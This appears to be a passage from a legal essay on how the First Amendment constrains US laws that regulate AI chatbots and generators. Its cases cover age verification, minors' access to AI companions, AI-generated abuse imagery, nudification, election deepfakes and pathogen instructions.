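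Ohio requires platforms to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. In June 2026, a divided Sixth Circuit reversed a ruling that had blocked the law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. Judge Eric Clay agreed with the Virginia court that such a law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, but he thought Ohio's passed. He distinguished *Brown* because Ohio did not restrict which ideas children could encounter once a parent had agreed, and because the state had better evidence, including the Surgeon General's warnings about depression and poor body image. Clay acknowledged that much of the research shows only correlation, which makes his reliance on it hard to reconcile with *Brown*.

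No other judge on the panel joined him on that point. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not shown what *Moody* requires of anyone who challenges a law as a whole. Judge Ritz dissented and would have held that the law fails strict scrutiny. The ruling therefore puts Ohio's law back in force, but no majority held that it survives strict scrutiny. *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* (So, 2026) reported that NetChoice planned to appeal. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) argued that NetChoice should win.

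Clay and Batchelder did agree that NetChoice could not assert the rights of the children who use its members' sites, though the Virginia judge had allowed it. This could matter a great deal for chatbots. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies asserted its users' right to receive information. If AI companies cannot do that for young users, they will have to rely on their own weaker claim to be speakers.

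The U.S. Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued. Bluesky and Nextdoor then said they would block every internet address in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). So adults in Mississippi stood to lose access because of a rule meant for children, much as Stevens had feared in *Reno*.

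### California's chatbot law

California's 2025 chatbot law requires operators to take steps to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors and to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The first duty fits *Paxton* fairly well, but the second raises a problem under *Brown*. It is unclear whether anyone has challenged this law, or another chatbot law for minors, in court. The website AI Challenge Watch tracks a suit over a state AI law, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, but that case is about AI-generated nude images.

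If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for pornography that would be obscene to minors, California can forbid the company to supply it, and under *Paxton* the state could probably require an age check to enforce the rule. If the same teenager asks how contraception works, the answer may be explicit, but it has serious value for a 15-year-old, so it is not obscene to minors. A rule that blocked it would repeat the mistake Congress made in the Communications Decency Act of 1996. California's sexual content rule is therefore safest if courts read "sexually explicit" to mean roughly what Texas meant by material harmful to minors.

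Age checks are also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a pornographic website. Texas requires them only on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual, and Thomas thought it reasonable to leave out the rest. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed stock of material to count, and most of its users may want help with homework or a spreadsheet. If a state made all of them prove their age, it would burden far more protected speech than Texas did. The Court expressly left open whether Texas could demand age checks for the innocent parts of a covered site. A state could reduce the burden by requiring the check only when someone asks for sexual material.

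Suicidal content is different because the Court has never treated discussion of suicide as unprotected for minors. A law aimed at that subject is content-based, so *Brown* calls for strict scrutiny. The *Harvard Law Review* comment concludes that even a law requiring age checks for violent video games, rather than banning their sale to minors, would fail because the games are protected for both adults and children and the evidence of harm is poor. The first reason applies equally to a chatbot's conversation about suicide.

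The second may not. Sewell Setzer's death is a far more serious harm than a child making loud noises, and a chatbot can reply to each message a suicidal teenager sends, which a game or novel can't do. Still, a handful of lawsuits does not establish how often chatbots make things worse or help. California would need research on that question and would have to show that its rule goes no further than necessary.

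The law may be easier to defend if a company can satisfy the protocol requirement by training its chatbot never to encourage suicide and to give out a crisis line number. A pupil could still ask why Ophelia drowns, and a grieving teenager could still talk about a friend who died. If regulators instead expected chatbots to avoid the subject, the law would probably fail. Even the narrower requirement has to pass strict scrutiny, so a state may find it easier to keep pornography from teenagers than to stop chatbots from encouraging them to kill themselves.

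### Barring minors from AI companions

Some proposals go further and would bar minors from using AI companions, meaning chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Barthold objects that the teenage suicide suits target the chatbot's message, and his objection is at least as strong against a ban on companion chatbots for minors. A chatbot is a companion largely because of what it says. It asks about the user's day, sympathises, and tells the user it missed him. A state that forbids this because of how it affects a child is making a content-based rule, as Congress did in 1996. The ban would also cover many harmless conversations. Companies would have to check adults' ages to enforce it, so it would burden speech that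 is fully protected for adults, and Thomas's footnote rules out intermediate scrutiny in that situation.

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) defends the states by interpreting the phrase "ordinary and appropriate means" in *Paxton* to mean that a state may restrict online whatever it may restrict offline, which covers much more than obscenity. This reads too much into the phrase. Thomas derived the power to check ages from an existing power to keep particular material from children, and a state has no such power over an ordinary love story, online or offline.

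A better defence would borrow from Judge Clay and argue that the state is regulating a product's design rather than ideas. The law would define a companion chatbot by features such as unprompted messages, memory of past conversations and rewards for returning every day. The state would offer evidence that those features harm children, and point out that teenagers can still ask an ordinary chatbot about anything. Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*.

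This defence has a reasonable chance with a law that requires a parent's consent, at least before judges who agree with Clay, but it is much weaker for an outright ban. Clay upheld Ohio's law as a "marginal burden" because parents could consent, and he warned that he was not approving consent rules that impose a state's judgment about subject matter. Drafting would also be difficult because a legislature would probably want to exempt tutoring and customer service bots. If it did so by naming the topics they discuss, a court could find the law content-based for the same reason as Virginia's.

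## Laws that ban particular AI outputs: abuse imagery, nudification, election deepfakes and dangerous instructions

Some laws ban particular AI outputs for adults as well as children. *Reno* suggests four questions about any such ban: whether the speech is already unprotected, whether the law's terms are clear, how much lawful speech it restricts, and whether a narrower rule would work as well. The government's legal position is strongest on sexual images of children, but it lost part of one case about such images in August 2026.

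### Anderegg and AI-generated abuse imagery

Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, of making sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model on his laptop. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment bars the possession charge. The government had conceded that the images showed no real child and that this charge rested only on what he kept in his home. He still faces the other three charges, which were not part of the appeal.

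The federal statute, passed in 2003, covers obscene images of minors whether or not the minor exists. The First Amendment does not normally protect obscenity, but the U.S. Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case in which police had found obscene films in a man's house. It held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

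*Stanley* does not protect photographs of real abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let Ohio punish people for possessing such photographs even at home, because the state was protecting the children in them and trying to destroy the market for the photographs. The Seventh Circuit therefore had to decide whether Anderegg's images were more like the films in *Stanley* or the photographs in *Osborne*.

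The *Anderegg* panel relied on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned images that merely appeared to show a minor, whether or not they were obscene. The Supreme Court struck down that ban because making a computer-generated image does not involve abusing a child. It also rejected four other justifications, all of which the government offered again in *Anderegg*: that abusers use such images to groom children, that viewing them encourages abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that investigators struggle to tell real images from generated ones. On the market argument, the Court reasoned that few people would risk prison by abusing real children if computer-generated images would do. The Court had left room for stronger evidence linking the images to abuse, but Judge John Lee wrote for the panel that the government had only repeated its old arguments.

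One step in this reasoning is open to question, because a justification too weak to support the 1996 law, struck down in 2002, might still support the 2003 law. The 1996 law covered a great deal of protected speech, whereas the 2003 law covers only obscenity, so much less of value is lost. The government raised this distinction, and the panel replied that *Stanley* protects even obscenity at home and that the Supreme Court had already rejected every reason offered for an exception.

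The ruling may protect few people in practice. *Stanley* gives nobody a right to be supplied with obscene material, so a company that generates it for customers cannot rely on it. Even someone who runs a model on his own computer has to produce an image before he can possess it, and the production charge against Anderegg stands.

Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. He cited Justice Thomas's 2002 warning that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child, and that the government might then have a compelling interest in banning some lawful images too. Lee added an argument the government had not made, that demand for generated images might feed demand for real ones, because researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. That would bring the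 case closer to *Osborne*, but the record contained too little evidence to decide the point.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

In 2002 the Court also did not rule on "morphed" pictures, which alter an innocent photograph of a real child, but it remarked that they are closer to real abuse imagery because they affect the interests of an actual child. Nudification tools can similarly turn a photograph of any clothed person into a realistic fake nude.

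In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law banning AI products from generating such images, with one legislator voting against. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image generator, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

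xAI's main argument is that the law lacks the limits that would confine it to that kind of harm. A filing quoted in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a column critical of both xAI and the law, lists them. The law applies even if the person in the picture consented, even if the company had no guilty knowledge, and even if nobody ever shared the image. It gives no protection to a provider that polices misuse, and has no exemption for images of artistic, political, medical, scientific or religious value. Its definition of "intimate parts" extends to the inner thigh. A woman who uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see it with a bikini instead could put Grok in breach. xAI also gave the court a picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers, which it says the law might cover, Gizmodo reported.

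Minnesota had already shown that it could write a narrower law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the state's supreme court held that a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent passed strict scrutiny. The ban applied only to intentional sharing without consent and exempted several kinds of legitimate speech. The state relied on those limits to defend that law, but they now weaken its position, because a court looking for a less restrictive alternative can point to the earlier law.

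Still, the 2020 case concerned people who share an image, whereas the nudification ban is meant to stop the image from being made. Minnesota could argue that waiting for someone to share a fake nude is too late, since the victim can rarely get it back, and that a company cannot tell from an uploaded photograph whether the person in it has agreed. These are decent reasons to regulate generation, and perhaps to have a strict rule on consent, but they don't explain why the law has no exemption for a medical illustration or a political cartoon.

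The state's legal response so far has been procedural. In a July brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) relied on *Moody*, which requires anyone challenging a whole law to show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones. If most of the images the law stops Grok from making are fake nudes of people who never agreed, a few examples of protected images, such as pictures of sumo wrestlers, won't be enough to strike down the whole law. xAI might do better by asking a court to protect specific categories of images and leave the rest of the law in force.

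On 4 September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's nudification law without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Such an order normally requires proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. Frank thought that a company facing such harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Eighth Circuit.

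That appeals court had already penalised delay in February 2026, when it refused to block Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explained. Three months is a much shorter wait, and a company needs some of that time to prepare a constitutional case. The Supreme Court has long treated even a brief loss of free speech rights as irreparable. So the ruling keeps the ban in force but is poor evidence that the ban will survive.

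### Election deepfakes in California and Montana

Judges have been much more skeptical of laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates or elections. Political speech gets the strongest First Amendment protection, and lies about politics are not in themselves an unprotected category of speech.

California's AB 2839 covered digitally altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Among other things, it banned showing a candidate doing or saying something he hadn't, if this was likely to harm his reputation or his chances of election. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. The law allowed parody only with a label disclosing the digital manipulation. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, challenged the law, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case.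 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

California argued that the law resembled the old rules against defamation and fraud, but Mendez disagreed. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and AB 2839 required neither. Defamation law addresses injury to reputation, but AB 2839 also covered likely damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects". The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. It also had a defect that the Communications Decency Act lacked, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. Someone could be sued over a fabricated video of a governor taking a bribe, but not over one of the governor rescuing a child from a flood.

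Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but the law failed because the state had less restrictive ways to protect them. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague. In his 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, he had agreed with Kohls that counter-speech, a public reply that exposes the fake, was one less restrictive option. Counter-speech is a good answer to a parody that circulates for weeks, but a weaker one to a convincing video released the night before an election, when few voters may see the correction.

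Montana's 2025 law applied only within 60 days of voting, exempted satire, and allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. But it too covered material made with "intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, had criticised candidates' voting records in mailers with AI-generated pictures of them holding pride flags. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel.

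The targets of Bartel's mailers filed complaints against him. On 20 August 2026, one day before the federal court hearing, the state official who polices campaigns decided that the mailers were satire and dismissed the complaints. The law's exemption for satire was evidently not clear enough to prevent them from being filed. Judge Susan Watters still granted a preliminary injunction in September, finding that Bartel would probably win on First Amendment grounds (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). Her order protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against others (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

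In January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar law in another suit by The Babylon Bee (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). States would probably do better to ban lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A law against faking an election official's voice to announce the wrong polling day would fit that description without restricting mockery of candidates.

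These cases offer limited guidance on rules for AI companies because Kohls and Bartel each chose a picture or video and published it as their own political message. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether an AI output is speech. Minnesota's nudification law, by contrast, applies to the company whose model makes the image. If judges share Conway's doubts in *Garcia*, xAI will have to show that it is a speaker, or that it may assert its users' rights, before it can rely on *Kohls*.

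### A law against instructions for making a pathogen

No court has ruled on a law forbidding AI models to explain how to make a biological weapon, but we can roughly predict how such a case would go. Suppose Congress bars companies from offering the public a model that gives step-by-step instructions for producing or spreading any pathogen on a published federal list, and the court treats the model's answers as speech covered by the First Amendment. The law exempts general explanations of biology and service to approved laboratories, and a company is liable only if it knew of the problem or failed to run reasonable tests.

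Dangerous instructions are not themselves a category of unprotected speech, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to create new categories by weighing the value of speech against its harm. Some instructions lose protection because of the speaker's intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. An AI company normally wants to avoid helping them. A law banning AI outputs that contain dangerous instructions would also be content-based, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

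The Supreme Court said in *Paxton* that it had only once upheld a speech law under that test, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law bans giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. The challengers wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court upheld the ban even for this teaching, reasoning that it could free up the group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate.

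Some of that reasoning would support the pathogen rule. The statute in *Holder* defined training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and the rule draws much the same line. Both leave people free to discuss and debate the subject. Preventing a deliberate epidemic is at least as compelling an interest as denying help to terrorists, and the instructions are far more directly connected to violence than a lesson in international law.

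But *Holder* concerned people who knowingly worked with a designated terrorist group, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about anthrax are presumably students, worried parents or novelists. The justices also deferred heavily to the government's judgment about national security and foreign affairs. Congress might get some of that deference for a law on biological weapons, but a state legislature should expect much less.

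Whether a court would uphold the rule would depend mostly on evidence. If the same instructions are already in journal articles, a challenger will question what banning them from chatbots alone achieves. This objection is serious because in *Brown* the Court struck down California's video game law partly for singling out one medium. The government could reply that a model answers follow-up questions and corrects a beginner's mistakes, which an article can't do. It would need tests showing that people with a model make more progress than people with a library and a search engine.

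The government would also have to address the alternatives. Congress could require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, or tighten access to the pathogens themselves. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does. That statute restricts much less speech, but it would rarely apply to an AI company, which has no such intent and usually knows nothing about the user. Checks on DNA orders would be harder to dismiss, and the government would have to show that they leave a significant risk unaddressed. If it could, the narrow rule would have a fair chance of being upheld. That chance would shrink as the rule widened to include the safety margin that Salib thinks regulators need.

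Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that banned models from producing "dangerous content" about biology, for the same reasons the Supreme Court struck down the ban on "indecent" material in *Reno*. A history of smallpox, an explanation of how vaccines work or an account of a laboratory's safety failures might all count as dangerous. Companies would have their models refuse anything close to the subject, and officials could choose which refusals to demand. Replacing prison with civil penalties would make the law slightly easier to defend, but AB 2839 relied on private lawsuits and Judge Mendez still found it too vague.

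Legislators might try to avoid strict scrutiny by regulating what software does rather than what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a ban on distributing software that breaks the encryption on DVDs. The court agreed that computer code can be speech, but held that the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, regardless of what the code might express to a reader. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against a magazine that had posted the program. The Sixth Circuit had taken a similar view of encryption code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and sent the case back for review under intermediate scrutiny.

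A biological safety rule could follow this approach where AI controls equipment. Congress could forbid connecting any AI model to a DNA synthesiser unless a separate system screens each order. The rule would apply to commands that make a machine assemble a sequence, which can cause harm without anyone reading them. Congress could probably also require companies to protect a powerful model's files from theft, since that duty does not depend on what the model tells its users.

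The same approach will not work for written instructions, which are dangerous only because a person understands and follows them. The government tried something like it in *Holder*, arguing that the ban on material support regulated conduct and only incidentally affected speech. The Court upheld the law but rejected that argument, because whether the challengers broke the law depended on what they said to the Kurdish group. A ban on pathogen instructions from chatbots would likewise depend on the content of the chatbot's output, even if the legislature described the ban as a rule about software.
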